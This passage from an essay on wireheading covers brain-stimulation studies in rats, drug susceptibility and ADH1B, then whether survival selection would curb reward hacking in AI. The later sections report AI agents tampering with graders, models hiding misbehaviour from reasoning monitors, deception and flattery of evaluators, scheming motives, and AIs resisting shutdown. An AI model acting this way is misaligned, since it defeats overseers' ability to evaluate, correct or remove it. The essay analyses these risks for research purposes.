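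Eight rats ignored both food and water almost completely, while the other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate. All eight that deprived themselves had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of nerve fibres running through the hypothalamus, or in a nearby area where its fibres come together. None of the others had an electrode in the bundle.

Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current itself removed the rats' hunger and thirst. They recorded when each rat stimulated itself, then turned off the stimulation lever and played the same pattern of current back into the rat's brain while it could press for food or water. The rats pressed for both about as much as usual. So the stimulation didn't remove their hunger or thirst, and they had neglected food and water because they were busy pressing the stimulation lever.

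### When rats choose the food

Animals that can press a button for brain stimulation do not always press it until they die. Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats did not, and in some experiments rats prefer the natural reward even when the electrode is in the right place. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let five hungry rats choose between sugar pellets and stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. Depending on the frequency of the current and the number of pellets, the rats either preferred sugar or had no clear preference.

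| Feature | Rossi and Stutz | McMurray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of current | The level that gave the fastest pressing | The lowest level that kept rats pressing at a set rate |
| How often a rat could get it | At every press | Once per trial, with a five-second wait between trials |
| Other food that day | None | A daily ration after the session |
| Result | 8 of 16 rats gave up food and water | Sugar preferred, or no preference |

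The daily ration can't explain the difference, since it gave McMurray's rats less reason to care about sugar. The strength and speed of the stimulation are better candidates. A rat that can press once or twice a second can collect roughly ten rewards in the time that one of McMurray's trials takes, and each reward may also be larger. (The studies differ in other ways too, including the kind of food, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

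Recent stimulation also affects what a rat chooses. In two experiments that Shizgal reviews, thirsty rats chose stimulation over water if the experimenter had just given them some stimulation, and chose water otherwise. So a rat's preference can reverse within minutes although its thirst hasn't changed.

The amount of work a reward requires also matters. When rats have to earn all their food in the test box and each pellet starts to require more presses, they press more and keep their intake fairly steady. When stimulation requires more presses, they take less of it. Rossi and Stutz's rats also had to earn all their food in the box, but each burst of current required only one press. An animal might therefore give up a hack that took a lot of work, much as Metoyer's agents solved their task again once each press of the reset carried a large enough penalty.

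Doctors reported similar behavior in a person in 1986. The patient, who could stimulate her own brain at home, spent entire days doing it. She neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. One case is little evidence of how common this would be, but the patient could presumably foresee the consequences better than a rat can.

Researchers have found that brain stimulation can be rewarding in vertebrates from goldfish to humans, so evolution has not made these animals' reward circuits resistant to it. Selection had no opportunity to do so, because their ancestors never had electrodes in their brains. Even if Rossi and Stutz's rats had been free to breed, selection would have had little effect, because the starving rats differed from the others in the position of the electrode, which their young wouldn't have inherited.

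### Are drugs too new for selection to have responded?

Drugs are a better test than implanted electrodes, because people and animals can find them without surgery. Rats and monkeys with unlimited access to intravenous stimulants will take them until they lose dangerous amounts of weight, and some die. If selection removes wireheading, we need to explain why animals are still vulnerable to these drugs.

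Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective*, argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them are new in evolutionary terms. Emotions evolved to guide behaviour by tracking what was good or bad for fitness, so a drug that produces a good feeling falsely signals a benefit. They also distinguish liking a reward from wanting it. A drug can keep strengthening the wanting after the pleasure has faded, which would explain why addicts often keep taking drugs they no longer enjoy.

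Concentrated drugs are too recent for selection to have removed susceptibility to them. Chemists isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century and cocaine around 1860, and doctors began using hypodermic syringes in the 1850s, so selection has had about seven human generations to act. Suppose 2 percent of the people who carry some inherited susceptibility become addicted, and addiction reduces the number of children they have by a fifth. The selection coefficient is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and after seven generations the share of the population that is susceptible would fall from 50 percent to about 49.3 percent. Even with a selection coefficient of 0.1, it would still be 32 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why widespread susceptibility to heroin is no evidence against selection.

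Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, think that this account leaves out the plants. Nicotine, cocaine and many other popular drugs are poisons that plants evolved to deter the animals that eat them. Animals have encountered such poisons for as long as they have eaten plants. Cytochrome P450 enzymes in the human liver break down plant toxins, among other things, and Sullivan and colleagues point to signs that the genes for these enzymes have been under selection, which has differed between populations. If our ancestors were exposed to nerve poisons all along, natural selection had plenty of time to make them unpleasant to us, so it is puzzling that people find them rewarding.

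One proposed explanation is that people evolved to use poisons such as nicotine, for instance against parasites. In *Tobacco use vs. helminths in Congo basin hunter-gatherers*, Roulette and colleagues (2014) tested this idea among the Aka, Central African foragers who smoke heavily and often have intestinal worms. Among 206 men, those with more of a nicotine by-product in their saliva had fewer worm eggs in their stools. This correlation fits the idea, but it doesn't show that smoking killed the worms, or that a taste for nicotine evolved for this purpose. If the taste did evolve that way, liking small amounts of nicotine would not be wireheading, because the reward would still serve the function it was selected for.

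The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are talking about different kinds of drug exposure. The liver enzymes show that our ancestors ate toxic plants, but not that anyone got a rewarding dose of nicotine or cocaine, since the enzymes process a huge range of chemicals. Most people's ancestors did not encounter tobacco or coca, a South American plant, until the last five hundred years. Dose and speed also make a large difference to learning. Someone who eats a toxic leaf gets a small amount of the drug slowly, along with a bitter taste and perhaps nausea, while smoking or injecting the drug delivers a large amount within seconds. In brain-stimulation experiments, even a one-second delay between the press and the current can make rats press less.

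So Nesse and Berridge have the stronger case for syringes and refined cocaine. But Sullivan and colleagues are right that novelty can't fully explain the use of substances that people have encountered in quantity for thousands of years, such as alcohol. Human genes show some evidence of an evolved response to alcohol.

### Alcohol and a gene that makes it unpleasant

The body breaks alcohol down in two main steps. One enzyme turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and another turns the acetaldehyde into something harmless. The gene ADH1B carries instructions for an enzyme in the first step. One variant of the gene produces an enzyme that works much faster than the usual form, so acetaldehyde can build up and make drinking unpleasant.

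Bierut, Goate and colleagues (2012) found in *ADH1B is associated with alcohol dependence and alcohol consumption in populations of European and African ancestry* that the fast variant cut the odds of alcohol dependence by about two thirds (odds ratio 0.34). The variant adds a punishment for drinking without changing how the brain's reward circuits respond to alcohol. This is one way for evolution to make up for a weakness it can't easily repair.

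The fast variant makes up around 70 percent of copies of the gene in East Asia but is rare in most of Europe and Africa. *Fast Principal-Component Analysis Reveals Convergent Evolution of ADH1B in Europe and East Asia* (Galinsky, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) found signs that selection had favoured it independently in Europe and East Asia, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for its spread.

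*The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations and expansion of rice domestication in history* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2010) estimates that the variant arose in East Asia between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, and reports that it was most common where people had grown rice longest. Rice can be fermented, so farmers would have had a steady supply of alcohol, and those who disliked it might have had more surviving children.

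A rough calculation suggests that protection from alcoholism would have had to be very valuable to do this alone. Suppose the variant started at one copy in 10,000 and reached 70 percent in 300 generations. Its odds rose by a factor of about 23,000, and the growth per generation was

23,000^(1/300) ≈ 1.034

which is an advantage of about 3.4 percent. Now suppose that 10 percent of people without the variant became dependent on alcohol. An odds ratio of 0.34 would lower this to about 3.6 percent, so the variant would save 6.4 people in every hundred from dependence. To produce an advantage of 3.4 percent, each case of dependence would have to cost more than half of a person's children. If only 5 percent became dependent, it would have to cost more than all of them. (The calculation ignores the fact that people carry two copies of the gene, and a higher starting frequency would make the required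 advantage smaller.)

Heavy drinking without dependence also does harm, through accidents, neglect of children and damage in pregnancy, so the explanation could still be right. But acetaldehyde might instead have helped people resist gut parasites, or the enzyme might have helped break down something else in a farmer's diet. The correlation with rice fits these explanations too, because rice farming changed what people ate and how closely they lived together. ADH1B is therefore good evidence that selection can spread a gene that protects against a drug, but weaker evidence that the gene spread because of the drug.

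### Smoking, survival and children

The evidence on tobacco comes from people who are alive now or died recently. In *Identifying genetic variants that affect viability in large cohorts*, Mostafavi, Berisa and colleagues (2017) looked for variants whose frequency changes with age. A variant that kills its carriers early should be rarer among the old than among the young. They used the genomes of nearly 60,000 Californians. They also used the ages reached by the parents of over 100,000 British volunteers, with the volunteers' genes as a proxy for their parents' genes.

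Very few common variants showed a large effect. One lies near CHRNA3, a gene for part of a receptor that nicotine acts on. Smokers who carry the variant tend to smoke more heavily. It became rarer with age, mainly among men. Joshi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) estimated a loss of 0.86 years of a father's life for each copy in *Variants near CHRNA3/5 and APOE have age- and sex-related effects on human lifespan*.

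This is a difference in survival, whereas fitness is measured by the number of descendants. Smoking mostly kills people after they have finished having children, when selection on survival is weak. A man who dies at 74 instead of 75 has usually had just as many children. The variant could still affect fitness a little if grandfathers help their grandchildren survive, or if heavy smoking lowers fertility, but the decline with age doesn't measure either effect.

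Susceptibility might even be associated with having children earlier. *Identification of 371 genetic variants for age at first sex and birth linked to externalising behaviour* (Mills, Tropf and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the genetic influences on early parenthood overlap with those on impulsive and risky behaviour, a category that usually includes substance use. Having children earlier doesn't necessarily mean having more of them, and the study doesn't show that the CHRNA3 variant has this effect. But the overlap is a reason not to assume that a shorter life means lower fitness.

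Ancient DNA can show whether a variant became more or less common before modern medicine and contraception. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Akbari, Barton and colleagues compared 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with 6,510 living people, and found strong evidence of selection at 347 places in the genome. They warn that these variants were linked to traits by studying people in industrial societies, so it is unclear why the variants were useful in the past. This is especially true of smoking, because nobody in Europe smoked tobacco before the sixteenth century. If a variant that now encourages smoking became rarer there in the Bronze Age, tobacco can't have been the reason.

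### Does satiety protect the reward signal?

Selection might also protect animals from wireheading without a separate gene for each drug. Tomasik suggests that rewards should shrink as an animal gets more of something, since the tenth meal of the day does much less for its fitness than the first. An animal with such rewards would get bored with pressing a button that triggered them.

Whether rats limit their own brain stimulation depends on where the electrodes are. Olds gave rats continuous access to self-stimulation for up to 48 hours. Those with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down sharply. One had pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started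 again at the same rate.

Shizgal's explanation is that the brain adjusts the value of a food's taste to the state of the body, so sugar is worth less to a full animal. The rewarding current seems to enter the circuit after this adjustment. If so, fullness can lower the value of food but not of the current. Shizgal also proposes that the current conveys how good a reward is, how soon it comes and how often, but not what it is. The rat learns that the lever gives something valuable but cannot tell that it is neither food nor water.

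Hunger can even increase self-stimulation. Olds found that at some electrode sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones, in one case three times as much at a particular current. At other sites, testosterone increased pressing. Gnazzo, Mourra and colleagues (2021) bred mice whose dopamine neurons respond to light and let them press a lever to switch the light on. Mice on restricted food learned to press faster than mice that could eat freely. Hunger normally makes an animal work harder for food, but here it made the mice work harder for the light, the only thing they could work for.

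One experiment suggests that rats don't always want as much current as possible. In *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two rats had a pair of levers. Both levers gave the same stimulation, but one raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. By switching between them, both rats kept the current within fairly narrow limits for hours. This might reflect a built-in limit on reward, or it might be a side effect of stronger current, which spreads further and can reach neurons that make it unpleasant.

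### Does habituation?

Satiety wears off between meals. Habituation is slower, and makes a better life come to feel ordinary. Two theories explain why selection would favour habituation, although neither has much to do with wireheading.

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing options. They assume that it has a highest and a lowest level and that people can't feel very small differences. For example, a forager might have a happiness scale from 0 to 10 and notice only differences of a full point. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 berries, one point is worth 100 berries, and the forager can't feel the difference between patches with 20 and 30. If the scale covers only 20 to 30, the forager can feel a difference of one berry. When the forager moves to a valley where patches hold 200 to 210,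 the scale has to move too to stay this precise, and 205 berries then feel no better than 25 did before. The best scale therefore keeps adjusting to what the person can expect.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They used the approach of Singh and colleagues, searching for the inner reward that leads a learner to collect the most of what the task actually pays. Their reward has three parts:

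reward = w1 × r + w2 × (r − expected) + w3 × (r − aspiration)

In this equation, r is the reward from the task, "expected" is the reward the agent has learned to expect, and "aspiration" is a standard it compares its reward with. The three weights set how much each part counts. Agents that used expectations and comparisons learned faster and collected more task reward than agents that used only r, especially when rewards were rare or the world changed, because dissatisfaction drove them to explore. They were also less happy. They did worse when the comparisons had too much influence or there were many similar options.

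Such a reward might not stop an agent from tampering. Suppose the reward counts only the second part, r minus the agent's expectation, and an agent that expects 2 finds a button that sets r to 10. The first press is worth 8. If the agent's expectation moves halfway towards r each time, the next three presses are worth 4, 2 and 1, so pressing soon becomes less attractive. But the agent now expects almost 10, and returning to honest work, where r is 2, would feel like a loss of nearly 8. It might keep pressing to avoid that loss, as a drug user might keep taking a drug to avoid withdrawal. An agent that can set the whole reward, after the expectation has been subtracted, gets the maximum every time, whatever it expects. The hypothalamic rats, whose pressing held steady for months, behaved as if their presses set the reward after the subtraction.

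The models support the idea that habituation aids learning and choice. The idea that it also defends against wireheading is conjecture, and any protection would depend on where in the circuit the tampering happens.

### Keeping the machinery out of reach

The simplest defence would be for an agent to have no way of triggering its own reward directly. Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, argued that it is dangerous for a mind to have too much access to its own workings. If people could control their pleasure systems at will, they could have the pleasure of success without achieving anything, and "that would be the end of everything". On this view, there is a reason that nobody can decide to feel as if they have just eaten a good meal.

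People can't set their own reward, but nobody has shown that selection against wireheading is the reason. The connection that would let an animal do so would first have to evolve, and it may never have been useful. Tomasik asks whether wireheading is rare because selection removed it or because even newly made minds seldom manage it, and doesn't claim to know. A test would need to compare the number of offspring among animals that differ in how easily they can trigger their own rewards. No such comparison exists for animals, and Kanagawa and Doya's simulations don't provide one because no agent in them could reach its reward signal.

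The barrier is also lower for some rewards than for others. Tomasik points out that some sexual rewards need little more than touch or the right image, while the pleasure of being loved depends on a belief about another person, which is much harder to fake. Sex with contraception is a clear case of proxy-seeking, since people get the reward without tampering with the reward signal and don't have children. Some people can also get comfort from beliefs they have reason to doubt, though they usually can't choose to hold those beliefs.

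Restricting an animal's access to its reward signal only prevents wireheading that it could do with its own body and brain. Humans got around the restriction with electrodes and syringes, which they built using intelligence that evolved for other reasons. Most people who know about heroin still don't take it, perhaps because they judge the prospect by what they care about now. Rats can't do that, and were protected only by not having a button to press.

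## Would survival selection prevent reward hacking in AI systems?

AI developers increasingly use language models to critique and grade work, including the models' own. Africa and Ting point out that this gives the models potential control over their reward signals. Selection can remove a wireheading trait that leaves its carriers with fewer descendants, so a designer might wonder whether to drop reward functions and let AI systems compete to survive.

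### Reward hacking in current AI training

Reward hacking remains common, and punishing it can make it harder to see. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite two examples from OpenAI. In 2025, researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. In a 2026 test of capabilities, about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some 700 also helped break into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tampering with a grader is wireheading if the grader sets the reward, but a test grade doesn't necessarily train the model, so this may not have been wireheading.

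In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen (2025) thinks many current models probably never learn some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they didn't happen to try them during training.

### The case for dropping the reward

Agents exploit flaws in written reward functions, and a capable agent may take control of the reward signal itself. Under survival selection, the designer would instead build a world where agents compete and need competence to stay in existence. An agent that uses its computing time to raise an internal number does less of what keeps it running, and competitors replace it. Schmidgall and Hays's Pong players reached the best possible score without a reward signal, but only after a hunger rule forced them to score.

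An obvious problem is that selection can be slow. A trait that reduces its carriers' offspring by a tenth takes about 44 generations to fall from half the population to 1 percent. If a generation means a new model every three months, that is 11 years. Agents that copied themselves every few minutes would reach 1 percent much sooner, but their designers would have less time to notice other traits that were spreading.

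Selection would also do nothing about an AI that finishes its work before inflating its own grade, or about thousands of copies that run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Removing the designer's reward function also wouldn't guarantee agents without rewards. Births and deaths give an agent too little to learn from, so agents that learn during their lives would probably evolve inner rewards.

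### Writing survival into the reward

One compromise is to keep the reward but make it measure survival or the spread of genes. The agent would then learn quickly from a signal that tracks what selection would have favoured.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives a reward for staying alive:

reward = log(probability of being alive at the next step)

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. An agent with a 90 percent chance of surviving one step and an 80 percent chance of surviving the next has a 72 percent chance of surviving both, and the two rewards add up to log 0.72. In Yoshida's test world, an agent has a battery level E between 0 and 100 and survives each step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), unless it has eaten a harmful object, which halves its chances. Its reward without the harmful object is therefore

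reward = −(E − 60)²/1000

This is 0, the best possible value, at a level of 60, and −1.6 at a level of 20, where the agent has a 20 percent chance of surviving the step.

If the reward depends on the battery meter, an agent that jams the meter at 60 gets the maximum reward while its battery runs down. An agent that leaves the meter alone can also learn a plan that makes it less likely to survive, because Yoshida's method maximises the average logarithm of the survival probability, which gives only a lower limit on the chance of survival. Suppose one plan leads half the time to certain survival and half the time to a 1 percent chance, while another always gives a 30 percent chance. Agents with the first plan survive 50.5 percent of the time, but the first plan's average reward is −2.3, compared with −1.2 for the second. The agent therefore learns the second plan, even though it is more likely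 to die under it.

A reward for staying alive also leaves out descendants. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek include them in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. They first define the kinship between agents i and j:

k(i, j) = number of genes on which i and j match / total number of genes

At each step, a living agent receives the sum of its kinship with every living agent, itself included. When it dies, it receives one last reward for the relatives it leaves behind:

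final reward = K_0 + γ × K_1 + γ² × K_2 + …

K_n is the agent's total kinship with everyone alive n steps after its death, and γ is the discount factor. In the simpler of the two worlds, each agent has a single gene and its children are exact copies. An agent with four living relatives gets 5 units of reward per step, counting itself. If all five lived for ever and γ were 0.9, this would be worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If the agent died at once and the other four lived on, its final reward would be 40. Its own life is therefore worth 10, and one additional relative could make up for its loss.

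The agents first learned to attack everyone, then to gather enough food to reproduce, and then to spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them, which passed their stored food on to the family. When Abrantes and colleagues put these families in a world with agents trained by a standard evolutionary algorithm, those agents quickly died out.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé propose three such rewards in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. The first counts each distinct living genotype once, weighted by its similarity to the agent's own, so a thousand clones earn no more than one. The second is their weighted tally of births and deaths. The third counts every living agent, like the kinship reward that Abrantes and colleagues used. Rosseau and colleagues have not yet tested these three. They tested a simpler version,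 in which an agent plays a game with another and receives

reward = own payoff + h × the other's payoff

where h is the fraction of genes on which the two match. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, so it pays when h × b is greater than c. The agents learned to help opponents that were similar enough, roughly as this rule predicts.

Even this careful reward differs slightly from fitness. If each gene has two equally common variants, two strangers match on half their genes by chance, so the agent is rewarded for helping a stranger whenever b is more than twice c. Biologists usually measure relatedness against the population average, which gives an average stranger a relatedness of zero. A gene for helping strangers at random would leave its carriers with fewer offspring, and the help wouldn't make the gene more common.

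Tampering is a bigger problem. Abrantes and colleagues write that their reward is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation, where the program can compare everyone's genes and the agents can't interfere. Outside a simulation, a computer would have to keep a list of living copies and their genes. An agent with access to the list could add false entries or edit its own gene. In the single-gene world, the last member of a family could raise its reward from 1 to 61 per step by relabelling itself as a member of a family of 60, without producing any offspring. If idle copies counted, an agent might also raise its reward without editing anything, by filling a disk with copies of itself. Writing fitness down as a reward therefore makes it possible again for the reward to differ from what it is meant to measure.

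### Survival is a different aim from usefulness

Avoiding written rewards would leave designers with a different problem: the agents best at persisting need not be the ones people want. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection is likely to shape AI even if nobody plans it. Natural selection requires only that AI systems differ from one another, that new versions resemble old ones, and that some get copied more than others, and all three are true. Hendrycks also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it.

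Suppose a company runs two AI systems. One is easy to switch off, while the other has become part of the company's daily operations and would be hard to remove. The second is more likely to still be running in a year, even if it does worse work. Or suppose one agent follows the rule "don't break the law" and another follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has all of the first's options and more, so under enough competition it will tend to spread. Hendrycks expects self-preservation, the pursuit of power and merely seeming useful to spread for similar reasons.

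These traits aren't inevitable. Hendrycks notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators, and that an agent may do better by giving resources to its offspring than by hoarding them. But the objection depends only on survival selection having no tendency of its own to favour what people want, so it still applies if some survivors don't seek power. The indolent cannibals of PolyWorld show how much the behaviour that survives can differ from what people want. Yaeger could fix that by changing a rule, but the designer of agents that earn money and rent computers would have much less control over the rules.

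### Breeding is not survival selection

However, people still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare this to domestication. Spaniels vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet the minimal conditions for natural selection just as wolves do. But breeders have long removed dogs that attack people, so dogs are mostly gentle. They accuse Hendrycks of using the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. They add that AI developers copy ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large jumps, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild.

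*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same position but predicts a different fault. If people select AI systems for being useful and pleasing, the systems should become sycophantic instead of domineering, and confirm their users' unrealistic beliefs.

Hendrycks answers that competition may largely determine what looks like the breeders' choice, because a company that selects for safety at the expense of performance may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

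Boudry and Friederich seem right that the direction of selection depends on what people choose to copy, and Hendrycks seems right that competition limits that choice. But Boudry and Friederich's reply doesn't help someone who wants to replace reward functions with survival selection, because it relies on people choosing what to copy, and under that proposal they would stop doing so. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures".

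If designers do choose, they need a test to tell good agents from bad, and agents can pass it without being good, as Avida's organisms did when they played dead. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. If deceiving the evaluators adds to the fitness an AI gets from its real ability, selection increases both deception and ability. For instance, if one line has a fitness of 10 from ability alone, and an equally able line gets another 3 from deception, the second grows 1.3 times as fast in each generation. After ten generations, its size relative to the first has increased almost 14-fold.

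Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that deceives its breeders to protect its selfish motives must already have those motives. That is a fair point about deliberate scheming, but Harris's result does not depend on motives. Any habit that leads evaluators to overrate a system, such as flattery or a confident tone, has the same effect as deliberate deception.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective task instead of human judgement. This would remove the benefit of flattering a judge, but it would also bring back the explicit fitness function. Agents can exploit such a function even when it is objective, as one did with the score in CoastRunners.

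### How closely does deployment resemble survival selection?

AI products last when people keep paying for them, and no single written score decides which ones do. Users switch to other systems, and companies withdraw some models and build on others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the training process itself as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but suggests that replacement after release could matter more in future. Selection among released products would resemble survival selection much more closely if agents could pay for their own computing power and make their own copies.

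Until then, AI systems depend on people, and Lo and Zhao show how this dependence could favour helpful behaviour. In their model, helping people takes resources that an AI could have used to copy itself. But copies of the same AI share weights and hardware, so one fault can disable them all, and people may restore the helpful ones first.

Some invented numbers show how this works. In a normal generation, each selfish copy leaves 2 copies and each helpful one leaves 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a shared failure stops everything, and people restore only the helpful copies. An entirely selfish line dies out at the first failure. If a fraction f of a line's copies are helpful, its long-run growth per generation is

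(2 − 0.5 × f)^0.9 × f^0.1

The line grows fastest at f = 0.4, by a factor of 1.55 per generation, compared with 1.44 if every copy is helpful. So selection favours some helpfulness here, but leaves 60 percent of the copies selfish. If people mistakenly restored more than about 31 percent of the selfish copies, or if that many could restore themselves, the best value of f would fall to zero.

Lo and Zhao reach similar conclusions in general. Helpfulness survives only if people can recognise it well enough and AI systems still need people, and even then there may be too little of it for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Under strict control with imperfect evaluation, very heavy penalties can make faking or evasion more advantageous than real compliance,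 and any good behaviour the control produced may fade once it ends.

### Which motives spread?

Mallen applies the idea of selection to "cognitive patterns" within a single AI, rather than to whole AI systems. A cognitive pattern is any computation that influences the AI's actions, such as a habit of picking up litter or a desire for reward. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, and developers then decide whether to deploy the trained AI. The patterns most likely to drive a deployed AI are therefore those selected because of the behaviour they produced.

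Several very different motives can cause the same behaviour that selection favours. Mallen describes tests in which developers truthfully offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive, to see whether it accepts.

| Motive | Why it does well in training | In the test | Once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting reward | It aims at the reward directly | Takes the reward and reveals itself | Probably keeps acting as if it were in training |
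| Wanting to be deployed | Reward helps it get deployed | Refuses, to avoid being changed | Tries to look good enough to stay in use |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | Deployment would give it power to use later | Likely to refuse, for the same reason | Seeks power when it sees a chance |
| A mixture of narrow habits | Each habit earns reward in its own setting | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

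As an example of a narrow habit, Mallen mentions a model from Anthropic's research that hacked its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

If the reward is flawed, an AI with the motives its developers intended earns slightly less than one that also exploits the flaw. Training could still produce the intended motives, because it never pushes an AI all the way to the maximum reward and developers can make those motives prominent from the start. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which could matter most.

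The model also helps explain when selection removes an urge to tamper. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the file where developers record its reward. If it edits the file but training uses a separate copy of the number, it has wasted effort it could have spent on the task. But if it can't edit the file, its best way to raise the number is to do the task well. That also raises the real reward, so training strengthens its desire for a high number. A motive for wireheading can therefore spread because the AI has had no chance to tamper.

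Mallen discusses a closer parallel with animals, an AI that cares about its own internal activity roughly as people care about feeling happy. Training tied this activity to success, so the AI behaves much like the other AIs in the table. But given the chance, it would enter an "experience machine" that supplied the feeling without the success.

### Less wireheading, but at what price?

A developer who rejected every AI that took the harmful offer would end up with fewer systems that want reward. Some of the AIs that passed would have the motives the developer intended. Others would have passed because they wanted to be deployed, or wanted something that deployment would help them get. Selecting on this test is useful only to the extent that developers can tell these two groups apart by other means.

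Survival selection applies a similar filter without anyone checking the results. It removes agents that neglect their work to stimulate themselves, but also agents that give up computing power when their owners ask or let their owners shut them down. Wireheads can be dangerous too, since a farsighted one might guard its power supply against anyone who tried to turn it off. But an AI that sets its reward to the maximum and stops working will usually be easy to notice and replace. An AI that never touches its reward, does good work and has quietly made itself impossible to remove is much harder to deal with, and survival selection would favour it.
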